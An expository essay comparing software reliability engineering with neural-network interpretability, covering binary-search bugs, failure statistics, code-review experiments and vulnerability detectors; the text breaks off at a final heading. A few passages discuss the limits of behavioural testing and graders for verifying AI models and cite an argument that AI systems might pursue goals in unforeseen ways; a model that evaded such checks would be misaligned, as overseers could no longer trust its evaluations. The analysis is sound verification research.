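# Why software still fails when engineers can read and rerun all of it, and what this suggests about neural networks

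## What engineers can read and rerun in software, and why it is compared with neural networks

Software is a set of instructions for a computer, which programmers write as text. An engineer who has the text can examine a program more fully than a builder can examine a bridge or a doctor can examine a patient. She can read every instruction, rerun the program under the same conditions, and record what happens inside it at each step. Large programs still fail in ways that nobody on the team expected.

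A neural network runs on the same machines, but it consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Chatbots and image classifiers are networks of this kind. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and a person looking at one usually cannot tell what it is for. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. They can copy, run and record the whole network as often as they like, and some people hope that this access will eventually make AI systems predictable. Software engineers have had the same kind of access for decades, so their track record is a natural place to test that hope.

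### One short program

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot hold the target, and repeating. It fits in nine lines:

```
search(list, target):
    left  = 0
    right = length(list) - 1
    while left <= right:
        middle = (left + right) / 2     (dropping any fraction)
        if list[middle] < target:       left  = middle + 1
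        else if list[middle] > target:  right = middle - 1
        else:                           return middle
    return "not in the list"
```

*Source access* means being able to read the full text of a program, which takes a minute for this program. *Deterministic execution* means that the same inputs and starting state always give the same run. Here, the same list and target always lead to the same comparisons. *Replay* means running a recorded execution again exactly as it happened. Saving the list and the target is enough to replay binary search, but a program that reads a clock or receives messages from other machines needs a fuller recording. *Instrumentation* means adding probes that record what a system does internally while it runs, such as a line that prints `left`, `right` and `middle` on each pass.

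The fifth line contains a mistake. Java, like many languages, commonly stores a whole number in 32 binary digits, which limits it to a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A sum above this limit wraps round to a negative number. In a sorted list of 1.5 billion items, the first pass sets `middle` to 749,999,999. The search succeeds if the target lies below that position, because every later sum stays under the limit. But if the target lies above it, `left` becomes 750,000,000 while `right` is still 1,499,999,999. Their sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297, and `middle` becomes −1,022,483,648. No list has an item at a negative position, so Java stops the program with an error.

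In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described how he had written this line into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The same mistake went undetected for two decades in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known textbook by Jon Bentley, who had proved his version correct and tested it. Anyone with the book and a computer could read the line and run it as often as they liked.

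### The counterparts in a neural network

Each kind of access has a rough equivalent for networks:

| | Binary search | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Source access | The nine lines | The weights, plus the architecture (the fixed scheme for combining weights with inputs) |
| Deterministic execution | Same list and target, same steps | Same weights, input and random seed, same output |
| Replay | Run the saved list and target again | Run the saved input and seed again |
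| Instrumentation | Print `left`, `right` and `middle` | Record the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce |

The random seed matters because a chatbot usually picks its words partly by chance, and fixing the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. (Getting exactly the same output twice takes more care than the table suggests, for networks and for large programs alike.)

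The first row leaves out an important difference, which is that source code has names to help people read it and weights don't. In the nine lines above, a person chose names such as `left` and `target` for this purpose. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, compares weights to a compiled binary, the machine instructions that remain after a computer has translated the source code and dropped the names. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he compares activations to the program's memory, which a reader has to work out how to divide into pieces that each mean one thing. This is often hard because many single units respond to several unrelated things. Olah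 expects the work to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

Early tests with language models as the readers gave similar results. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found, mostly from single runs, that Claude Opus 5.5 relied on local arithmetic and familiar datasets.

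Access to an AI model also comes in degrees. The glossary in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) classifies access to activations and gradients (measures of how the output would change if the weights changed) as grey-box, and reserves "white-box" for access to the full weights, the training data and the training process. Under voluntary arrangements before a model's release, outside evaluators mostly see only its behaviour. The hope about predictability concerns white-box access, where the analyst has all of this information.

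### Faults, failures and what counts as right

We can call the fifth line a mistake only if we have a *specification*, a statement of what a system must do. A specification for binary search might require the program, given a sorted list, to return the target's position or report that the target is absent. By that standard, the line is a *fault*, or bug, which is a defect in a program or design. It was a *latent fault* while it went unnoticed in Java's library. A *failure* is an occasion when a system does not do what it should, such as the crash that a user eventually reported. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard reference for this vocabulary. It adds a middle term, the *error*, which is a wrong internal state through which a fault leads to a failure, such as the negative value of `middle` here.

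A *vulnerability* is a fault that an attacker could use. Bloch warns that the negative position has unpredictable results in C, which does not check list positions. An attacker who could choose the list and the target might make the program access memory outside the list, and the line would then be a vulnerability as well.

Testing also needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether a test's output is right. An easy one for binary search is to search the list item by item, which is slower, and compare the answers.

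Where the fault lies depends partly on the specification. *A survey of binary search* mentions many discussions about whether to blame the algorithm or the integer type. If the specification had promised correct results only for lists of up to a billion items, the fifth line would have been fine. One could also argue that the averaging is right, that Java's addition works exactly as its designers specified, and that the problem comes from combining the two. On that reading, the crash is a very small *emergent failure*, which arises from the interaction of parts even though each part may work correctly on its own. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service failure in a way that allows both views, because either the system did not comply with its specification or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

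A chatbot has no comparable specification. "Be helpful and avoid harm" does not determine which of two replies is correct, and the oracle, the standard used to judge an output, is often somebody's opinion of the reply. People can still recognise many failures, but identifying the fault behind one is harder because nobody wrote down what a particular weight should be.

### Explaining, finding and predicting

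Access could help with three different jobs, and the history of binary search looks quite different for each.

**Explaining a failure after it happened** is where being able to read and rerun the code helps most. An engineer who has the list and the target that caused the crash can rerun the code with them and reproduce it. Printing `middle` shows a negative number, and only one line could have produced it. Finding the cause should take an afternoon at most.

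**Finding faults before they cause harm** is different because the engineer isn't given a failing input and has to suspect one. Bloch recalls Bentley asking a class of new doctoral students to write a binary search. Most of their versions were broken, and Bentley dissected one in front of them, but neither he nor the students noticed the overflow. Lists of a billion items were, as Bloch says, inconceivable in the 1980s, so although everyone could read the code, they had no reason to ask whether it would work at that size.

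**Predicting behaviour in conditions never tried** is the most demanding, since it covers every input. A sorted list of ten 32-bit numbers can have about 6 × 10⁸⁹ different contents, far too many to try. Bloch adds that for programs whose parts run at the same time, a tester would also have to cover all the internal states.

Engineers can read code instead of testing every possible input. Olah explains that code describes a program's behaviour without growing exponentially as the possible inputs multiply, so a reader who understands a line understands it for all lists at once. This is the best argument that source access helps engineers predict what a program will do, and it is a good one, but the reader's understanding rests on assumptions. Bentley assumed that his line computed an average. It does for the whole numbers of mathematics, but in Java it does so only up to a limit that appears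 nowhere in the nine lines.

A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM relies on the fact that a single failing case shows that a program is wrong, while showing that it is right takes an argument. Replay only reproduces cases that have already occurred, so it cannot show by itself that a program is right. After offering replacements for the faulty line, Bloch wrote that he strongly suspected the program was now free of bugs but did not know. In February 2008 he added a correction because Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, had noticed that the 1999 C standard did not guarantee that the proposed fix for C would work.

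### The argument from software

The hope that access will make networks predictable has a respectable source. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) Olah listed six advantages that he has over people who study brains:

- He can record the response of every neuron to any number of inputs, without noise, and go back to the same neurons later.
- He has all the connections and also their strengths.
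- Many networks for images reuse the same weights across the picture, which can cut the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more.
- He can construct an input from scratch to find out what makes a neuron respond.
- He can switch neurons off or edit them.
- Every researcher can study the exact same network.

In principle, he wrote, this is all that anyone needs to reason a network through, though he called the job tricky. His comparison was with neuroscience, and he promised no predictability. The stronger claim, that full access and cheap exact reruns will by themselves make AI behaviour predictable, goes beyond his essay, and it is the claim that the record of software puts under pressure:

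1. Suppose that full access and cheap exact reruns are sufficient to make a system's behaviour predictable.
2. Ordinary software offers both.
3. Ordinary software still fails unexpectedly.
4. So the two are not sufficient.

This is a counterexample only to the claim that access is enough. Access can still be very useful, even indispensable. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of argument. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models that act identically throughout an evaluation, but a record of their internal states can if the models compute their answers differently. The paper explicitly does not claim that white-box access solves verification in general.

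A good deal of commercial software surely fails partly because firms ship code they have barely read, and we learn little from those failures about the limits of reading. But neglect does not explain the failure of Bentley's program, which he proved correct, tested and published. The argument therefore rests on cases like his, in which competent people used the access they had.

The other reply is that networks may differ from programs. The four steps refute only a general rule, so someone could still claim that access is sufficient for networks in particular. They would then need to explain what makes networks easier. Some items on Olah's list might help, such as the heavy reuse of weights, though engineers routinely switch off and edit parts of software too. But networks lack names and a specification, and they are very large. The largest language models Olah had in mind in 2022 already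 had hundreds of billions of weights. On balance, the evidence suggests that networks are the harder case, though the four steps do not prove it.

### Other uses of the same comparison

People often compare AI with software to support a different conclusion. In one popular explanation, ordinary software is the easier case because careful readers can find a bug in the code and fix it for good, whereas a network's bad behaviour comes from the combined effect of more training data than anyone could read. The contrast is fair about repair, but it makes software sound more manageable than it is. People who draw it may concede that it doesn't hold for distributed systems, parallel code, or complicated interactions between software and human procedures. Those exceptions cover banks, hospitals, telephone networks and most of the internet, though they don't cover binary search.

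*AI Is Not Software*, a 2024 essay, argues that AI should not be classed as software. Programmers decide what they want and write instructions for it, while a model "grows" out of data and a training algorithm, with no list of required features and no unit tests (small checks, set in advance, that each part does what it should). When a model misbehaves, developers usually train it further or change the prompt. They rarely go back to the data and the algorithm, which are the closest thing it has to source code. Several commenters objected. One preferred to call the weights data and the code that applies them software. Another pointed out that engineers already wrap models in ordinary programs that restrict what the models can do.

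The argument from software relies only on features that networks share, namely a complete description, exact reruns and internal records, so the dispute over the word matters less than the essay's point about specifications. A practice that depends on knowing the right answer may not carry over to networks. The essay also claims that a program's instructions entirely determine how it fails. That is true of binary search, but it did not help anyone foresee the crash.

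A third group takes computer security as a warning. *AI safety mindset*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI safety and computer security call for much the same habits of thought. Security engineers face intelligent opponents who look for any flaw, and AI safety researchers may face systems cleverer than themselves that find unforeseen ways of pursuing a goal. *Security Mindset*, which draws on more than twenty years of security failures, goes further, claiming that a system will exhibit any failure mode its designers did not deliberately guard against. That is too strong as a general law, since many programs survive conditions nobody planned for.

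Critics of the security comparison answer that the mathematics of training is not an adversary, so nothing is trying to outwit the researcher unless she has already built a misaligned system. They are right that the comparison assumes an opponent, but readers missed the bug in binary search for two decades even though no opponent was involved.

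## Theory: how much testing a claim of rare failure requires

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Some programs are small enough to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) estimated that a modest 32-core machine could, in less than a day, try every input to a program that takes 27 binary digits. But most programs people depend on take far more than that, and many carry information over from one input to the next. Engineers therefore test a sample of inputs and try to infer how the program will behave on the rest.

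Software reliability researchers had settled most of the statistics by the early 1990s. The basic calculation uses only the inputs and whether each output was right, so it applies to neural networks as well as to aircraft flight control software.

### Why a deterministic program fails at unpredictable times

A probability of failure may seem odd for a deterministic program. Bloch's binary search always crashes when the list and target make the sum overflow, and never otherwise. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some software experts once dismissed reliability figures as meaningless because programs are deterministic.

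The chance comes from outside the program, because nobody knows which inputs will trigger the remaining faults or when one will next occur. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) separates the way a fault causes a failure, which is deterministic, from the series of failures that users experience, which is not. Suppose that one search in a million at some company involves a list long enough to cause an overflow and a target in the half of the list that triggers it. Each search there has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, although nothing in the code is random. Another company that runs the same nine lines but only searches short lists has no chance of failure.

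A program's reliability depends on its *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The same program can therefore have different reliability figures under different profiles.

### The arithmetic of rare failure

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for software that lives depend on. They assumed that every input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure, whatever happened on earlier inputs. (Salako and Zhao (2022) note that people often make this assumption because it is mathematically convenient.) One input passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* inputs in a row all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

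**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

which is close to *np* when *np* is small. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand inputs give a 0.1% chance of failure and a million inputs give a 63% chance.

Their main example is a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If it reads its sensors ten times a second, it handles 360,000 inputs per mission, so *p* can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for one failure would still be 114 years, and one failure would be very weak evidence about the true rate.

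Such targets are less excessive than they look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, which raises the chance that at least one of them will fail.

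Testers of critical software usually hope to see no failures, and ask what they can claim if they see none. A program that fails each test with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests. This chance equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*, meaning that a program with a higher *p* would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

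So 3,000 clean tests support a claim of less than one failure per thousand uses, and 30,000 support a claim of less than one per ten thousand. For software that runs continuously, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give equivalent figures in hours in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. A claim of less than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour needs 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

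Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After a program has run for *t* hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must have almost that much confidence before testing, because the test adds very little.

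The method works for modest targets, though. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has a software system that shuts it down in an emergency, and this system was originally required to fail at most once per 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence justified this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one failure per 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and extensive tests after licensing supported it with high confidence.

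### Repairing the program as testing goes on

All this assumes that the program doesn't change, but real teams fix faults as they find them. A *reliability growth model* is meant to account for the resulting improvement. It fits a curve to the times between failures during debugging and extends the curve to estimate how reliable the repaired program is.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target. The 23rd would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second, the wait for that fault alone would be 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last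 necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it does less good. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, and testing had taken 70 times that long. They also cite Edward Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

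Repairs can also make a program worse, and there is no limit to how much worse. Littlewood thinks the cautious approach for safety-critical software is to treat it as a new program after each repair and count only the failure-free operation since then. A developer who retrains a network after every bad answer has the same problem, and it is probably worse because retraining can change many weights at once.

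### When tests run faster than real use

Butler and Finelli found an exception to their own pessimism. Let *K* be the number of inputs per hour in real use, *t* the length of the mission in hours and *P* the failure probability that the target allows. The mission has *Kt* inputs, so each input may fail with probability of about *P*/*Kt*, and a tester should expect to need *Kt*/*P* inputs to see one failure. If each test takes time *R*, then

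**expected test time = RKt / P**

A system that acts rarely has a small *K*, so a tester can run through centuries of its working life in a short time. For the same ten-hour mission and one-in-a-billion target, with a tenth of a second per test, the results are:

| Inputs in real use | Inputs per mission | Expected test time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 360,000 | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 600 | 1,900 years |
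| 1 an hour | 10 | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 0.42 | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 0.014 | 16 days |

The authors doubted this would help much with the systems they cared about. Flight controls need ten or more inputs a second. Systems that act less often usually do more work per input, which raises *R*, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Fast testing doesn't make the growth models practical either. For a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than it runs, finding the last necessary fault in the six programs would still take 19 to 66 years.

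*R* is small for a neural network because a developer can spread the test runs over thousands of chips. If a network makes one decision a month, and somebody can produce millions of realistic cases with known answers, the formula gives a very encouraging result.

Suppose a popular chatbot answers a billion requests a day, and its developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that it will give fewer than one disastrous answer a year on average. A year brings 365 billion requests, so the 3/*n* rule calls for about 1.1 trillion clean tests. A test takes roughly as much computing as a real answer, so the testing would take about as much computing as three years of the chatbot's entire traffic. However many requests such a claim covers, the developer needs three times as many clean tests.

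A thousand exact replays of one prompt with the same seed count as only one test. Developers can run the prompt with new seeds to estimate how often the model fails on it, but they learn nothing from those runs about prompts that nobody has tried.

### Where the test inputs come from

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests follow the operational profile, meaning that each kind of input appears as often in testing as in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, because a very small difference can invalidate the result. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records of past use usually omit that mode. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's plant, the software will fail there despite a record with no failures.

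People also overlook inputs because they do not think of them as inputs. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The paper goes further for an operating system, suggesting that exactly the same recorded inputs would have to occur again. This seems stricter than the mathematics requires. A tester can rely on random draws from the right population, just as a pollster can sample voters without interviewing all of them. But past use is a fair sample of future use only if nothing important changes. In the 1980s, lists of a billion items did not occur, so binary search would have passed any number of tests drawn from the usage profile of the time, and the results would have been correct for that decade.

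A chatbot's profile is unusually hard to estimate because it changes whenever people find a new use for the chatbot or its developer sells it to a new industry. Attackers are a bigger difficulty because they choose their inputs. An attacker may send nothing but a prompt that ordinary users would type once in a trillion requests, so the 3/*n* bound does not apply to attacks.

### Who decides that an answer is right

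The rule also assumes a perfect test oracle. In the trials that Ashmore describes, the oracle was an executable formal specification, which is close to the best kind of oracle available. The program alone could run about a million cases a second on each core, but with the oracle switched on, the rate fell to 320.

About twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in a short review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that fast, cheap computers had eased the statistical problem by letting engineers simulate very long periods of operation. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle and the test harness (the software that feeds in the inputs and imitates the surroundings) are completely trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that the harness hides failures, even a trillion tests cannot by themselves make a tester more than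 99% confident that failures are rare.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how much a small doubt can raise the estimated chance of failure. An expert might be 99% sure that a system fails less than once per 100,000 demands, and say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, about a thousand times the expert's bound. Tests without failures soon rule out a system that always fails, so the worst-case estimate normally falls. But they cannot remove doubt about the oracle, because a broken oracle would also report no failures.

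If the person or model that grades a chatbot misses half of the bad answers at random, the bound on the failure rate only doubles, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. But if the grader never recognises a certain kind of bad answer, such as a plausible error in a field it knows nothing about, no number of tests can limit how common that kind might be. False alarms also make real failures harder to find. If one answer in a million is bad and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, somebody has to check about a thousand false alarms for each real failure.

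### Crediting proofs and good practice

These calculations don't use access to the source code. Engineers who have read the code, followed a careful process or proved something about the program surely know more than a tester who sees only its outputs, and Littlewood and Strigini spent much of their 1993 paper examining how much more.

They found that a development method's past success adds little confidence, at least in numbers that anyone could defend. Suppose a method has produced ten systems and all ten met their targets. An observer who started with no opinion of the method should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses its target. Combining this record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either would alone, but the gain falls well short of what is needed. They concluded that nobody at the time could confirm such extreme reliability in complex software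 before it had seen a great deal of use.

They did not claim that such software was impossible to build. US telephone switches, which ran complex programs, reportedly had no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The engineers may have been as good as they thought, but the only proof was years of operation. Later writers often credited them with a fixed numerical limit, but they did not set one. In 2011 they wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence that people can collect about it.

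By then they preferred to treat careful work, such as code reviews and proofs, as evidence for a *probability of perfection*, the probability that a program contains no relevant faults. They reasoned that such work aims to remove every fault. If it succeeds, the program never fails, but if it doesn't, it gives little indication of whether the program will fail once a year or once a century.

Littlewood had already shown how this could help a plant with two safety systems. If the complex main system fails once per 10,000 demands and the simple backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the two fail together at most once per million demands (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²), even if a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take three million clean tests at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that whether the backup contains a fault is unrelated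 to when the main system fails. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, which experiments on separately written versions had contradicted. The assumption would still be wrong if both teams had misunderstood the plant in the same way.

A program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however much it is used, but even a small failure rate will probably lead to a failure if enough copies run for long enough.

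The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Applying the idea to a chatbot is difficult even before that, because perfection means meeting a specification, and a chatbot has one only for the occasional narrow, exact rule.

### Whether design faults have probabilities at all

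Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the chance of success is usually not the same each time a program runs. Their simplest example is a program whose counter cannot go above 65,535. It works 65,535 times, which looks like overwhelming evidence, and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without trouble and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also object to adding up hours across copies, since a million copies that each run for one hour do not show that any of them would survive a second hour.

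Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples break the rules of the method. A tester must define a trial and start each one from the same known state, with the memory cleared, so the counter never builds up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the failure to sample the relevant dates a textbook mistake. They think the simple model suits a reactor's shutdown system, where a year may pass between demands, and point to more general models for cases it does not fit.

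The defenders are right about the mathematics, but a tester can sample the relevant dates only if she realises that dates are relevant, and the GPS program shows how easily competent people miss this kind of dependency. A simple chatbot is easier to test in this one respect than much ordinary software, because it can start each conversation with the same weights and an empty history. An AI agent that keeps notes and works for days does not have this advantage.

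Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on DO-178, the development standard for aircraft software, together with formal proof. They write that in nearly 30 years of service, no airliner in passenger use has been destroyed because software developed to the standard failed to do what its requirements said. The record is impressive, though it leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini agree that it is impressive but point out that relying on it is a statistical argument with the numbers left out. Anyone applying it to a new aircraft would have to show that most of the earlier systems met their targets and that following the standard was the reason. Neither side believes that testing alone can establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before an aircraft enters service.

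## Controlled experiments: how many known faults people and tools find

The arithmetic of rare failure ignores what engineers can learn by reading a program's code. Reading the code should help, and controlled experiments can measure how much, at least on small programs. Experimenters give reviewers or tools code with known faults, which are either recorded mistakes by the original programmers or faults the experimenters planted. The share of these faults that the reviewers or tools find is the *detection rate*.

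A detection rate covers only the faults on the experimenters' list. Faults that nobody knows about are probably harder to find, since a natural fault is listed only after somebody has noticed it. The list can also be incomplete. In one comparison of code reading with testing, moderately experienced testers found many faults that the experimenters had not planted, while code readers found none of these.

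### Reading code against running it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) recruited 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four test programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 known faults in total, some original and some planted. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read.

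Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program:

- **Code readers** had the code and the specification but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece computed, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared this with the specification.
- **Functional testers** had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code.
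- **Structural testers** could read and run the program, and had to write tests that together executed every statement. They received the specification only afterwards, to judge the outputs.

On average, participants found half of the faults in a program, though some found none and others found all of them. Professionals found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading than the average for functional and structural testing, and 11 points more by functional testing than by structural testing. Combined with the overall average, these differences imply detection rates of roughly 60% for reading, 50% for functional testing and 39% for structural testing. The professionals also found about 1.5 more faults per hour by reading. In one group of students, reading tied with functional testing, and in the other the three techniques did not differ.

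Professionals found more faults when they read the source without running the program than when they could run it, which is good evidence that source access is valuable. But even then they missed about four faults in ten, in programs only a few pages long.

The testers ran tests that executed 97% of the statements on average but made only 68% of the faults visible in the output. They noticed about 70% of those visible faults and missed the rest, even though the output in front of them was wrong.

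Experience was only weakly related to how many faults people found. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between years of experience and faults found was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The eight most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience, found more faults than their colleagues. But when Basili and Selby compared percentages, the senior group did not clearly do better than the middle group, who averaged 11 years.

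The professionals also thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%, so a team that stops looking when it feels finished will probably stop too early. Code readers estimated their own thoroughness fairly well, but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results.

*A comparison of software verification techniques*, NASA's report on the experiment, concluded that reading caught the most errors at the lowest cost. The laboratory then made reading part of its normal process. *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) reports that, to the researchers' surprise, this had very little effect on the number of defects. The researchers suspected that people read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In a further experiment, developers who knew they could not test afterwards did read more effectively. People may therefore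 detect a larger share of faults in an experiment than they would at work, where reading is one check among several.

### Reviewers looking for security holes

A more recent experiment distinguishes people who could not recognise a fault from people who were not looking for it. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 volunteers to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. 105 of the volunteers had worked as professional developers for at least three years. The invitation did not mention security.

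Each volunteer saw one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random. The first was *SQL injection*, a textbook fault in which a program puts a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can type text that changes the command. The second was a missing check for negative numbers, so an employee who entered minus five as the number of holiday days to buy would receive money instead of paying it. The volunteers could see everything they needed to spot either fault. Checking the input before using it fixes both.

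After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it at first | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection found it once they were warned that the code was vulnerable. They already knew enough to find it, and several explained that they had been checking for good programming style or correctness instead. The warning helped much less with the negative number. Most reviewers who had missed it still did not see the problem when they looked again, even though the code was short and they knew it was vulnerable. Some of them mistook an ordinary bug, which the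 researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

Years of professional experience did not predict success here either. People did better if they reviewed code often and if they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own. The volunteers had little at stake, and Braz and colleagues accept that developers may pay more attention to a project they work on.

Another research team hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. The people who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have been more willing to call something a fault, which would raise their detection rate even if they were no better at telling real faults from false ones.

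### Automated detectors and false alarms

False alarms matter even more when judging tools, because a tool can flag thousands of items. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing detectors on 2,402 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each vulnerability had entered the US government's public database at least a year after its first trace in a project's records. Together the detectors found 1,059 of them, or 44%.

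That figure is not the success rate of tools that search source code. For about half of the vulnerabilities, no detector could use the available records, for instance because the code was in a language it did not handle. Of the 1,213 that at least one detector could examine, the five together missed only 154. But only two of the five look for faults directly in source code. The others work from bug reports or from changes that programmers made to the code, and by then someone had often noticed a problem. Many of the long delays came after the repair but before anyone had published the vulnerability, so a long delay does not mean that the fault had stayed hidden.

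Finding 1,059 out of 1,213 sounds impressive, but the researchers also ran the detectors on harmless cases from the same projects. The percentages here come from their counts:

| Detector | What it reads | Vulnerable cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemVul | Bug reports | 525 of 683 (77%) | 273 of 549 (50%) |
| PatchRNN | Changes to code, with the programmer's message | 444 of 660 (67%) | 496 of 616 (81%) |
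| VulCurator | Bug reports paired with changes | 109 of 210 (52%) | 84 of 156 (54%) |
| LineVul | Source code | 219 of 486 (45%) | 473 of 476 (99%) |
| DeepDFA | Source code | 323 of 393 (82%) | 151 of 157 (96%) |

Only MemVul flagged vulnerable cases more often than harmless ones. DeepDFA had the highest detection rate, but it flagged nearly everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools, because a harmless case usually contained several times as many items as a vulnerable one, which probably gave each tool more chances to raise a false alarm. Even so, a program that flagged every case would have found all 1,213 vulnerable ones, and these counts give little reason to think that the five detectors reached their total by being much more selective.

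Even a far better tool would raise more false alarms than it found real faults, as the chatbot grader did. In a program with 10 vulnerable functions out of 10,000, a tool that caught 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless ones would find 8 vulnerable functions and raise about 500 false alarms. A person sorting through them all would probably miss some of the 8.

The five detectors are small, specialised models. Sridharkumar and colleagues also built a detector that draws on more of a project's written discussion, and it did better than a general language model working alone. These results are weak evidence about today's best language models, which have found old faults in live projects. Those discoveries do not provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the models missed.

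### A second reader, or a second version

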